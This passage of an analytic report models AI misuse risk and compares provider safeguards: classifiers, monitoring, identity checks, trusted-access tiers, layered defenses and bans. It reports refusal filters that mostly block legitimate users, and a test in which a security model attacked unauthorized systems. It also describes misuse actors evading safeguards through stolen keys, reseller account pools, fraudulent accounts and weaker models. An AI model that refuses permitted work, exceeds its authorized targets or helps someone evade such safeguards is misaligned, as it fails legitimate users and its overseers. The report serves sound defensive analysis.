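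In the models of two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, estimated risk was lower with the AI available in 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. The reduction also came partly from the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower for a world with AI than the ranges the researchers had used for a world without it. Narrower ranges can lower the mean even if the middle estimate stays the same.

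For example, suppose damage is lognormally distributed with a median of $10 million in both cases. With a 90% range of $1 million to $100 million, the mean is about $27 million. With a range of $5 million to $20 million, it is about $11 million. Expected damage appears to fall by almost 60% only because the estimator expressed more certainty.

Murray and colleagues also ran both kinds of sensitivity analysis. To divide the increase in risk among the factors, they compared the logarithms of the changes. For example, if AI tripled the number of actors and doubled their chance of success, the total risk would rise sixfold, and they would attribute ln 3 / ln 6, or 61%, of the increase to the number of actors. The number of attempts per actor was not the largest contributor in any of the nine scenarios. In a separate analysis, all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty. Unlike in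 the bioterrorism model, no single research project would resolve most of it.

### Spotting false precision

A number has false precision when it looks more certain than the evidence supports, for example because it has too many digits. Righetti's simulation estimates that 981,000 people would be able to make a virus with AI, with a 90% range of 206,000 to 4.87 million. With a range that wide, "about a million" would be just as informative as 981,000.

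A large number of simulation runs can also give a false impression of accuracy. Righetti used 100,000 runs for the main results. More runs reduce random variation in the results, but they add no evidence about how many people want to start an epidemic. If the inputs are wrong, the results will be consistent but still wrong.

Checking whether a conclusion holds when the inputs change is more informative. Righetti values each life at $8.75 million, so the 12,000 additional deaths a year in the AI scenario represent a loss of about $105 billion. Righetti concludes that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 additional deaths, or a loss of about $53 billion. That loss is well short of the financial threshold, but there are still thousands of deaths, so the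 conclusion holds with either set of figures.

A conclusion that changes with small adjustments needs more caution. If a company's policy required a safeguard at $100 billion but not at $90 billion, the company could not use Righetti's model or the reviewers' estimates to determine whether it had reached the threshold. It would have to decide how much it was willing to spend to avoid being wrong.

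### Questions for a reviewer

Someone reviewing a population model should ask:

- Who is missing? Righetti's model leaves out states and larger organizations, so an analyst would have to add them separately.
- Do all the factors cover the same period? The first round of the worm survey asked about capability and willingness over three months, and the second used a longer period. A three-month probability needs converting before it goes into an annual formula.
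- Is each central estimate a mean, a median or a most likely value? Murray and colleagues note that experts tend to give the most likely value. They therefore fit a distribution to each expert's answers before calculating a mean.
- Does the model fit the past? Righetti's central estimates imply about 0.26 releases of a virus by lone attackers in 30 years, which fits the absence of any known deliberate epidemic. But if the true rate were ten times higher, there would still be about a 7% chance of no releases in that time, so the historical record cannot show that the estimate is right.
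- How much of the harm comes from extreme events? Most of the estimates Righetti compared put the average epidemic at 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.
- Can defenders and attackers respond to each other? Murray and colleagues leave out improvements in defense, and analysts dispute whether probabilities can describe attackers who adapt.
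- Which input, moved to the other end of its plausible range, would change the decision? If none would, more research on the inputs may not be worth the delay.

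## Choosing safeguards for a mixed population

Once an analyst has estimated the harm from each type of actor, a company can compare safeguards by how much of that harm each would prevent:

Value of a safeguard = sum over types of (expected harm from the type × share the safeguard prevents) − cost to legitimate users − running cost

No company seems to have published what share of misuse its safeguards prevent for each type of actor, so an analyst has to infer these shares from known cases and from how each safeguard works.

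### Refusals and classifiers

A model can refuse a request, or a classifier can block the request before the model answers. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has added filters to its most capable models since the study of 832 banned accounts. These filters block clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, as soon as someone asks for it.

A filter on harmful requests should stop most dabblers but fewer fraudsters, because a deceptive email can look like ordinary marketing. Skilled groups can disguise what a task is for. A company can also design a filter for the wrong type of actor, as Anthropic did when its biology classifier, meant to stop novices, let two scientists' toxin projects through.

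The main drawback arises because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. In an example OpenAI published, GPT-5.5 refused by default to write an exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and offered a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. With trusted access, the model produced a working demonstration. In biology, Anthropic acknowledged that its Fable 5 model was not yet usable for professional research, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to a weaker model. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record each switch to the weaker model, since it affects whether others can reproduce their work.

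Even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate users if misuse is rare. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model about computer security and 100 of them are misuse actors. A filter that catches 90% of the misuse actors and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else will block 90 misuse actors and 999 legitimate users.

### Monitoring and bans

Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, so it can catch people whose individual requests seem harmless. It is well suited to catching tool sellers, who may spend weeks on one product, and extortion groups, who name their victims. Guru and colleagues report that, because counting techniques can miss the riskiest actors, Anthropic is also developing ways to detect an AI agent that is running an attack by itself, for example by choosing its next move inside a network without human input.

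Monitoring misses actors who finish before anyone notices, such as the criminal who built and launched a credential theft operation in under six hours. It also requires the provider to keep records of what customers do, which many businesses don't want. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, for instance, does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explained that most Bedrock customers therefore could not join the company's trusted-access program for security work.

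A ban may be enough for a dabbler but not for a tool seller with paying customers. Bans work worst when the actor is using someone else's account. For about three weeks, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective used one stolen API key, a code that lets software use a model. According to Anthropic, their targets in that time included a French retail chain. Disabling a stolen key stops the thief but also interrupts the legitimate customer's service.

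### Identity checks

Identity checks make a new account harder to get. They should deter dabblers who want to stay anonymous and slow down banned fraudsters, and they may give investigators a name. But they do not reveal what someone intends. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks, would presumably have passed any check of identity or profession. A state-backed group can also pass by using real people who have genuine documents.

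Companies can also make stolen credentials less useful. Anthropic requires organizations in its cyber program to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. A seven-day limit would have cut the three weeks of attacks to at most one week, unless the thieves could also steal the replacement keys.

These measures inconvenience legitimate users. According to OpenAI, an individual who wants trusted access for cybersecurity needs a paid plan, identity verification and a physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone does not count. The program is not available in every region, and support staff cannot override a failed verification. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. OpenAI also had to remove some individual users' access because of a technical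 error in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

Volunteers and hobbyists may give up on an application that a patient criminal is willing to complete. A company should therefore count both the legitimate users it rejects and those who never finish applying.

### Trusted access in 2026

Trusted access existed on a small scale in May 2025, when Anthropic reported manually vetting some users for access to models without certain classifier restrictions. OpenAI introduced its cyber program in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes the program's expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

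On October 6, 2026, Anthropic divided its program into three access tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes. OpenAI now has two, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations, including open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is exploitable |
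| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations only; up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests, development of exploits and attack tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations authorized to test critical systems such as power grids; up to 25 users | Attack tests on those systems, research into the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newest, such as GPT-6.2 Astra |
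| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialized for security work |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the latter. It reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. Members of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) move into this tier. That earlier program gave selected organizations Anthropic's strongest model to secure critical software. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data.

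GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November, needs separate approval even within Daybreak Red. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) that OpenAI gives the model its highest rating for cyber risk and trained it to attack only authorized targets. In a test that surrounded the assigned target with other systems that were easy to break into, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of them in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. The lower rate reduces the risk of accidents, but the test does not show what would happen if a customer lied about being authorized to attack a target.

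The programs for biologists put more emphasis on the applicant's institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the organization's mission, someone responsible for watching for insider threats, and a report of any suspected misuse within 24 hours. The insider controls matter because identity checks are least likely to stop skilled employees. OpenAI has offered a specialized biology model to eligible organizations worldwide since September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic's equivalent program is by invitation only.

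### Who could still get in, and who is left out

Few dabblers or fraudsters could qualify for the higher tiers. For example, a small testing firm without a recognized accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and evidence of recent client work. A state-backed group could meet these conditions with a front company, or break into a firm that Anthropic has already approved.

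The lowest tier is easier to enter, and the line between researchers and criminals is not always clear. Anthropic reports that one attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. Such a bounty history might help a criminal look like a legitimate applicant for Defense Access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of an application form, OpenAI acknowledges that its checks will not prevent all misuse, but expects them to reduce the risk substantially in combination with its other safeguards.

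Some legitimate defenders will be left out. In its October explanation, Anthropic listed several possible reasons, including difficulty verifying an organization and the risk that someone could legally compel the organization to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These decisions affect competition, because security firms increasingly depend on access to the best models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the AI companies as a new center of power in cybersecurity.

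A company can help some of the people it excludes by giving them results instead of access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the Mythos model in the background and give the customer only a patch or an alert. Customers cannot ask the model for an exploit. This should limit misuse by every type of actor, including one with a convincing false identity. But a list of flaws in a program could still help someone attack it, so the provider needs to confirm that customers own the code they submit.

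### Sharing between companies

A provider that tells others about a misuse actor can stop the actor from switching to another AI company. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic shares technical indicators and investigative findings with partners in government and industry. Sharing is most useful against organized actors who divide their work among several providers, as the dating app studio did. It does little against dabblers, whom nobody bothers to report, or people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

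When companies act on each other's reports, they also spread each other's mistakes. A security researcher wrongly banned by one company could normally switch to another company's model, but may instead lose access to all of these companies' models. Sharing technical details of an attack, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers, carries less of this risk than sharing names.

### Why layers protect less than they seem to

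Companies usually combine several of these safeguards, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose each layer stops 99% of the easy actors, who make up 90% of the population, but only 20% of the hard ones, who make up the other 10%. The share that gets past one layer is:

(0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.80) = 8.9%

If getting past one layer told you nothing about an actor's chance of getting past the next, two layers would let through 8.9% of 8.9%, or 0.8%. But most of those who get past the first layer are hard actors, who are also likely to get past the second:

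(0.9 × 0.01²) + (0.1 × 0.80²) = 6.4%

| Number of layers | Let through, if layers were independent | Actually let through | Hard actors' share of those let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 6.4% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 5.1% | Almost 100% |

In a test on the whole population, the second layer would stop 91% of actors. Placed behind the first, it stops only 28% of those who reach it. The general rule for two equally strong layers, where q is an actor's chance of getting past one of them, is:

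Share let through = (average of q)² + variance of q

The first term is the prediction for independent layers. The variance measures how much actors differ, so the error disappears only if all actors have the same chance.

It may therefore be better to add a layer that works on the hard group, even if it looks weak by itself. For example, a check that stops 80% of hard actors but only half of the easy ones would stop just 53% of the population on its own. Behind the first layer, it would reduce the share of actors who get through to about 2%, whereas a second copy of the first layer would reduce it only to 6.4%.

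The calculation also assumes that each layer independently has a 20% chance of stopping a hard actor, but real layers may fail together. For example, someone who takes over an approved security firm's account gets past both the identity check and the strictest filters. Testers should therefore try to get past the whole set of safeguards, and companies should report the results separately for each type of actor.

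### What delay achieves

Some safeguards only delay an actor, and how much harm that prevents depends on persistence. Under Righetti's estimates for lone bioterrorists, about 1/t of those who try for at least a month are willing to spend t months. If a safeguard adds d months to a task that takes t months, then:

Share of successful actors removed = 1 − t / (t + d) = d / (t + d)

| Added delay | Three-month task | Six-month task | Twelve-month task |
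|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| 3 months | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 6 months | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 12 months | 80% | 67% | 50% |

Adding three months to a three-month task halves the share of people who finish it, from one in three to one in six. The same delay reduces the share who finish a twelve-month task by only a fifth, because someone willing to spend a year on a task is likely to be willing to spend 15 months.

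The result would be different if a safeguard slowed every step by the same proportion. Doubling the time a task takes halves the number of actors who finish it, whether the task took three months or twelve. A single obstacle at the start, such as an identity check, is more like a fixed delay, while repeated interruptions are more like a proportional one. Repeated interruptions also slow legitimate users throughout their work.

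The 1/t curve may underestimate the value of delay. The median estimates in Righetti's survey fall faster, and imply that adding three months to a three-month task would stop 57% of the people who would otherwise finish it. For a twelve-month task, the figure would be about 33%, assuming people quit at a steady rate in the second year. Neither set of estimates covers cybercriminals.

### Choosing defenses as a game

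The calculations so far treat an actor's choice of attack as fixed, but actors may switch to a different attack when a company strengthens one defense. Economists and computer scientists model this with a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender knows how likely each type of attacker is, but not which type will appear.

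The defender chooses a strategy x to minimize:

Expected harm = sum over types θ of p(θ) × H(x, a, θ)

Here p(θ) is the share of attackers of type θ, and H is the harm from attack a. Each type chooses the attack that gives it the highest payoff against x. If there is only one type and its gain always equals the defender's loss, this becomes the minimax rule.

In a hypothetical example, a company's reviewers can stop 60% of attempts on a coding tool and 40% on a messaging tool, or any other split that adds up to 100 percentage points. Fraudsters value success on the messaging tool three times as much as on the coding tool, and two extortion groups have the opposite preference. Each fraudster or group makes one attempt. A successful fraudster does $10,000 of damage and a successful extortion group does $1 million, whichever tool they use.

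| Number of fraudsters | Harm if reviewers stop 25% on the coding tool | Harm if they stop 50% | Harm if they stop 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.75 million | $1.5 million | $1.25 million |
| 400 | $2.5 million | $3 million | $3.5 million |

The company should concentrate on the coding tool to stop the groups if there are 100 fraudsters, and on the messaging tool if there are 400. If it considered only the most dangerous type, it would choose 75% in both cases, which would cost an extra $1 million a year with 400 fraudsters.

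The best choices are 25% and 75% because actors start to switch tools beyond those points. If reviewers stopped more than 75% of attempts on the coding tool, the groups would do better on the barely defended messaging tool. At exactly 25% or 75%, one type of actor does equally well on either tool, and the table uses the usual convention that it chooses the tool on which it does less harm.

Finding the best strategy gets much harder as the number of types grows, as Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006). Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues developed a faster method in *Playing Games for Security* (2008). In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport had already begun using software based on this method to randomize the times and places of vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols.

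### Attackers who choose imperfectly

Real attackers misjudge their chances or don't compare all their options. Quantal response, a model that the economists McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, assumes that better options are more likely but not certain to be chosen:

Chance of choosing attack a = e^(λU(a)) / sum over all attacks b of e^(λU(b))

U is the attacker's expected payoff, and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the best option. At λ = 0, the attacker chooses at random. As λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always picking the best option, as the basic Stackelberg game assumes.

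This can change the best defense. In the example with 400 fraudsters, give each actor a payoff of 3 for success on the preferred tool and 1 on the other, and set λ to 2. Stopping 25% of attempts on the coding tool would now lead to about $3.5 million of harm instead of the predicted $2.5 million, because half of the indifferent fraudsters would choose the less protected tool. The best share of attempts to stop rises to about 44%, with expected harm of about $2.9 million. A defense designed for perfect attackers can be fragile if it depends on them choosing exactly as the model predicts.

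*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), by Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, tested these ideas on 547 people who played a total of 11,102 simple games. Players chose which target to attack after seeing the reward, the penalty and the chance of being caught at each one. The researchers fitted a version of quantal response that gave each of these factors its own weight. Defenses based on it did better than MATCH, a method that protects against departures from perfect choice without modeling them. Against security intelligence experts, who played more rationally than people recruited online, the advantage over MATCH was smaller, but the fitted model still beat a defense that assumed perfect rationality.

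Quantal response did less well in tests on poaching. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (2017), Kar, Ford and colleagues compared 41 models on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. A combination of decision trees, which learn rules directly from past cases, predicted poaching better than models similar to quantal response. During a one-month field test of the decision trees, rangers found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares that poachers had not yet set. The test showed that the predictions could be useful, but it did not measure how much poaching they prevented. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2020), Xu, Gholami and colleagues reported later field tests suggesting that such predictions also work in another Ugandan park and in Cambodia.

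An AI company with plenty of data might likewise do better with a model that learns from past cases than with a formula for how people choose. But a company finds misuse only where it looks, just as rangers find snares only where they patrol. A model that learns from these records can send investigators back to the same places, so some checks should be random.

### Patching what attackers will use

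Organizations have used a population approach for years to decide which software flaws to fix first. Many rank flaws by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores their severity from 0 to 10. A high score means that exploiting the flaw could do serious damage, but it doesn't indicate how likely anyone is to try. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, publishes both.

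FIRST compared two rules for choosing what to patch, using 139,473 flaws and the attacks that followed in October 2023.

| Rule | Share of all flaws patched | Share of exploited flaws patched | Share of patched flaws that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS score of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The EPSS rule required about one-twentieth of the work of the severity rule, but it missed 37% of the flaws that attackers used, compared with 18% for the severity rule. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much damage those missed flaws could do. These figures predate the version of EPSS that FIRST released in March 2025, so they do not measure how well the current version works. They also predate the rise in automated attacks in 2026.

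EPSS also provides little information about rare, targeted attacks. It is trained on exploitation that security sensors detect, which may not include a state-backed group's single use of a flaw against one victim. An organization can rank flaws by multiplying the chance of exploitation by the likely damage. A flaw with a 1% chance of causing $50 million of damage is then more urgent than one with a 40% chance of causing $100,000.

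Attackers may exploit so few flaws because they avoid unnecessary work. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2022) describes a criminal who attacks many computers at once and must pay a fixed cost to develop each exploit. While enough computers remain vulnerable to an old exploit, a new one is not worth the cost. The model predicts that these attackers will usually exploit only one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are simple to exploit, and be slow to adopt new exploits. The researchers found all three patterns in about two million attack records.

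AI may be changing this by making exploits cheaper to develop. Suppose a new exploit would earn a criminal $5,000 a month more than the old one. It would pay for itself in ten months if it cost $50,000 to develop, but in one month if it cost $5,000. In November 2026, Google described an automated attack in which software turned new security patches into working exploits, an early sign of what lower costs make possible. Organizations that have postponed low-priority patches because attackers were slow to use new flaws now have less time to install them.

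## How offenders respond to warnings, bans and takedowns

A safeguard's value depends on what people do after it stops them. Some give up and some try again later. Others switch to another tool, provider, method or target, which criminologists call displacement. The actors who remain are usually more determined than those who leave, so a safeguard also changes who attempts misuse afterward. AI companies have published little about this. The best evidence comes from other online offenses, where researchers have measured responses to police takedowns and warning messages.

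### Seizing attack-for-hire websites

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which knock victims offline by flooding them with traffic. Plans start at a few dollars a month, and using one takes little skill. Customers include teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam and gamers who want to disconnect an opponent.

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used decoy computers to count attacks. Attackers mistook the decoys for machines they could bounce traffic off. The decoys recorded attacks from many booters, so when a customer switched booters, their attacks were usually still counted. The researchers modeled the normal trend and seasonal variation, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level.

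| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a teenager over vDOS, a large booter (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police shut down Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences a creator of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
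| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers found the dips in attacks first and then matched them to events, so some matches could be coincidences. But differences between countries make a real effect more likely. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation. Collier and colleagues think this was retaliation, which a model would miss if it assumed offenders only stop or move.

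The 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. From March 2019, attacks grew again in the booters' own published totals but not in the decoy data. The researchers believe booters were switching to a method that the decoys couldn't detect. So even a count covering a whole market can show a fall in crime when offenders have only changed their method.

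Police tried again on a larger scale, seizing about 60 booter domains in December 2022 and May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the results with four sets of attack data, including the booters' own totals.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
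| Effect on attacks worldwide | Fell 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | No clear change |

The fall after the first wave may overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks sometimes drop at Christmas anyway.

All 11 operators whose sites police seized in May came back. If they had been as likely to quit as operators were in December, about five would have closed, and the chance of all 11 returning would have been 0.52¹¹, or less than one in 1,000. But police had already seized nine of the 11 sites in December, so most of these operators had already shown that they would come back. They had also become faster, and roughly half of the nine had a working site within about an hour of registering a new address.

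The customers are harder to follow. Reopened booters attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals, yet the number of attacks recovered, partly because new booters appeared. Vu and colleagues also hosted the police notices on the seized sites, so they could see who tried to visit. About 25% of the 653,107 internet addresses they recorded tried more than one seized site, which suggests that many customers already knew of an alternative. The researchers couldn't track visitors to the booters that police had left alone, so they couldn't tell how many customers found one that worked.

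Some booter customers didn't notice that the service had been seized, so the seizure couldn't deter them. One, probably a reseller, had software that was still sending attack requests to a seized booter months later.

A smaller obstacle also had a large effect on the booter vDOS. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. The other 89% may have gone to another booter instead of stopping.

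### Police advertising aimed at young users

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google ads that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. The ads warned young users that denial-of-service attacks are illegal.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on victims in the UK and the US, assuming that attackers often choose victims in their own country. They scaled both series to start at 100 in June 2016 and measured the slope of each. In 2017, the slope was 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the ad campaign, the UK slope fell to −0.1, while the US slope rose to 6.8. UK attacks began growing again a few months after the campaign ended.

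Attacks in the UK stopped growing but didn't fall, which suggests that the ads discouraged new users more than existing ones. Vu and colleagues report that the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds and that similar ads elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term effects. The study compared two countries and wasn't a randomized trial, so something other than the ads could have slowed the growth.

For the 2022 operation, the agency also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. The sites received 7,001 visits in two months, most in a short burst. According to *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the Cambridge research, the aim was to make customers worry that the next booter they tried might belong to the police. Forum members did become more afraid of arrest, and far fewer called booters legal than five years earlier.

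### Warnings to people seeking illegal sexual material

Warning messages have stronger evidence behind them, because researchers can randomly assign who sees one. In three Australian trials, researchers advertised fake pornography sites to young men. People who clicked went either straight to the site's entrance page or to a warning first, and the researchers counted how many tried to enter. Two trials used "barely legal" pornography, in which adult performers look younger, as a legal stand-in for child sexual abuse material. In the third, the site offered free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman.

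The trials are *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021), *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) and *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024). The 2021 result below is for the message about arrest, as reported by CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that reviews crime prevention programs.

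| Trial | People in the trial | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning | Share of would-be visitors turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 419 | 73% | 48% | 34% |
| 2022 | 528 | 60% | 43% (text) or 38% (animation) | 28% or 37% |
| 2024 | 474 | About 75% | 35% to 47% | 37% to 53% |

The last column is calculated here from the two before it. The participants didn't know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to behave better than usual. In the 2024 trial, the deterrent message had the largest effect, but messages offering therapeutic help also turned many people away, so fear of arrest may not fully explain the results. None of the trials included a blank pop-up, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the interruption alone.

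The 2022 trial also shows that a warning turned away many of the less committed visitors, leaving a more committed group. Of the people who reached the entrance page without a warning, 64% tried to enter, compared with about 79% of those who had clicked past one.

The researchers monitored only one site, so they don't know whether the people who turned back found similar material elsewhere. The figures are therefore upper limits on the share who stopped altogether.

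A larger evaluation covered Pornhub in the UK, which from February 2021 showed a warning to anyone who used search terms linked to child sexual abuse material. In March 2022 the site added a chatbot that directed people to anonymous counseling. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined 2.18 million browsing sessions with at least one warning. Almost 82% of these sessions had only one warning. In 5,637 sessions, or about 0.3%, the user kept searching for such material despite repeated warnings.

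The share of searches that triggered a warning fell from 0.101% in July 2021 to 0.080% a year later. It rose to 0.088% in July 2023, when the chatbot was off, which suggests that the chatbot added to the warning's effect. About 2.8 million chatbot displays led to only 1,656 requests for information and 68 known calls or chats with counselors.

These figures probably overstate how often people stopped. Someone who clears their browsing history starts a new session, so one persistent person can look like several who stopped after a single warning. A person who switched to search terms the site didn't recognize would also appear to have stopped. The researchers also had no data from before the warnings began. Most people who received a warning stayed on Pornhub and watched other videos, but the researchers don't know whether they later looked for illegal material elsewhere.

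### Warnings to hackers

Hackers who have already broken into a computer are less easily discouraged. For *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), Maimon and colleagues set up computers for hackers to attack. Some displayed a warning banner once an intruder got in. One experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the other used 502 and recorded 3,768.

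The warning banner shortened intrusions, but it didn't make intruders leave immediately or reduce the number of intrusions. It shortened repeat intrusions less on computers with fast internet connections. These computers may be worth more to hackers, though the experiments didn't test that explanation. A count of intrusions alone would have shown no benefit from the banner, so analysts should measure what actors do after a warning as well as how often they return.

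The results may not apply to the most skilled attackers. According to START, a terrorism research consortium, Maimon thinks the results don't extend to government and financial networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers.

### How often crime moves elsewhere

Locks and cameras can reduce crime without displacing all of it. In a 2009 review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers found displacement in 26% of their observations. In 27% they found a fall in crime beyond the project's target, known as diffusion of benefits. Where they could compare the amounts, displacement to nearby areas was usually smaller than the project's reduction in crime. Prichard and colleagues think their warning about sharing images may also have had a wider benefit, by turning away people who only wanted to look at them.

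Most of the projects in the review dealt with physical crime, and moving elsewhere is often easier online. A burglar who moves has to learn a new neighborhood, while someone who loses access to a chatbot can open another in seconds. Software written for one AI model often needs only small changes to work with another, and people can open spare accounts in advance.

Finding and trusting a new criminal service takes effort. This may be why reopened booters lost so many visitors, and why closing the HackForums section where customers compared booters had the longest-lasting effect of the five events. The alternatives to an AI product are mostly legal and well known, so the booter studies may underestimate how readily a misuse actor would switch to another AI company.

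### Bans and resold access to AI

The clearest published case of an AI company's ban failing to stop an actor concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic prohibits unauthorized distillation, partly because its safeguards do not carry over to the new model. Anthropic says in its September report that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. The operators used two main pools of fraudulent accounts, and quickly shifted to the second after Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts.

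The case shows that a ban may barely delay a prepared actor. But it involved a single actor with the resources of a large technology company, so it provides little evidence about how a fraudster would respond, let alone a dabbler.

Resellers could make bans less effective against ordinary actors too. According to Anthropic, these services create thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. When a provider bans one of the accounts, the reseller can replace it, so the customer may not need to be persistent. But a ban that shuts down the reseller interrupts many customers at once.

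Actors can also move to a less protected model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract hacking skills from Fable but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The avian influenza researcher in Anthropic's biology cases also switched to a less protected model. Strengthening only the newest model can therefore push misuse onto the same provider's older models.

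Evidence that offenders switch to open-weight models is weaker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported that attackers use cheap open models, and Google has described an attack that partly used models on the attackers' own hardware. Neither account shows that a ban or refusal prompted the choice, and the reason could have been price or privacy. In 2026, forum members still complained that models they could run themselves were slow and less useful, which would have discouraged some from switching. Nobody seems to have published the share of banned actors who switch to open-weight models, so an analyst has to assume a range and raise it as those models improve.

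### Entering the responses in a model

For each type, an analyst can divide the actors whom a safeguard blocks into those who stop, those who return after a delay and those who move:

Share of harm prevented = share blocked × [stop + (delay × share of the year lost) + (move × reduction in harm after moving)]

The three shares add up to 1. Many offenders have short careers and would have quit soon anyway, so "stop" should count only those who quit because of the safeguard, including actors who run out of patience during a delay.

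In the hypothetical example below, a company bans every actor of three types. Those who return lose 10% of the year, and those who move do 80% as much harm as before.

| Type | Yearly harm without the ban | Stop | Delay | Move | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabblers | $100,000 | 70% | 20% | 10% | $74,000 (74%) |
| Fraudsters | $4 million | 20% | 40% | 40% | $1.28 million (32%) |
| Extortion groups | $5 million | 5% | 35% | 60% | $1.03 million (21%) |
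| All | $9.1 million | | | | $2.38 million (26%) |

The company can't see the harm done by actors who have moved, so its own records would show harm involving its models falling by 67%, although the true reduction is 26%.

The result depends heavily on how much harm people do after moving:

| Harm after moving, compared with before | Total harm prevented |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 100% | 16% |
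| 120% | 6% |

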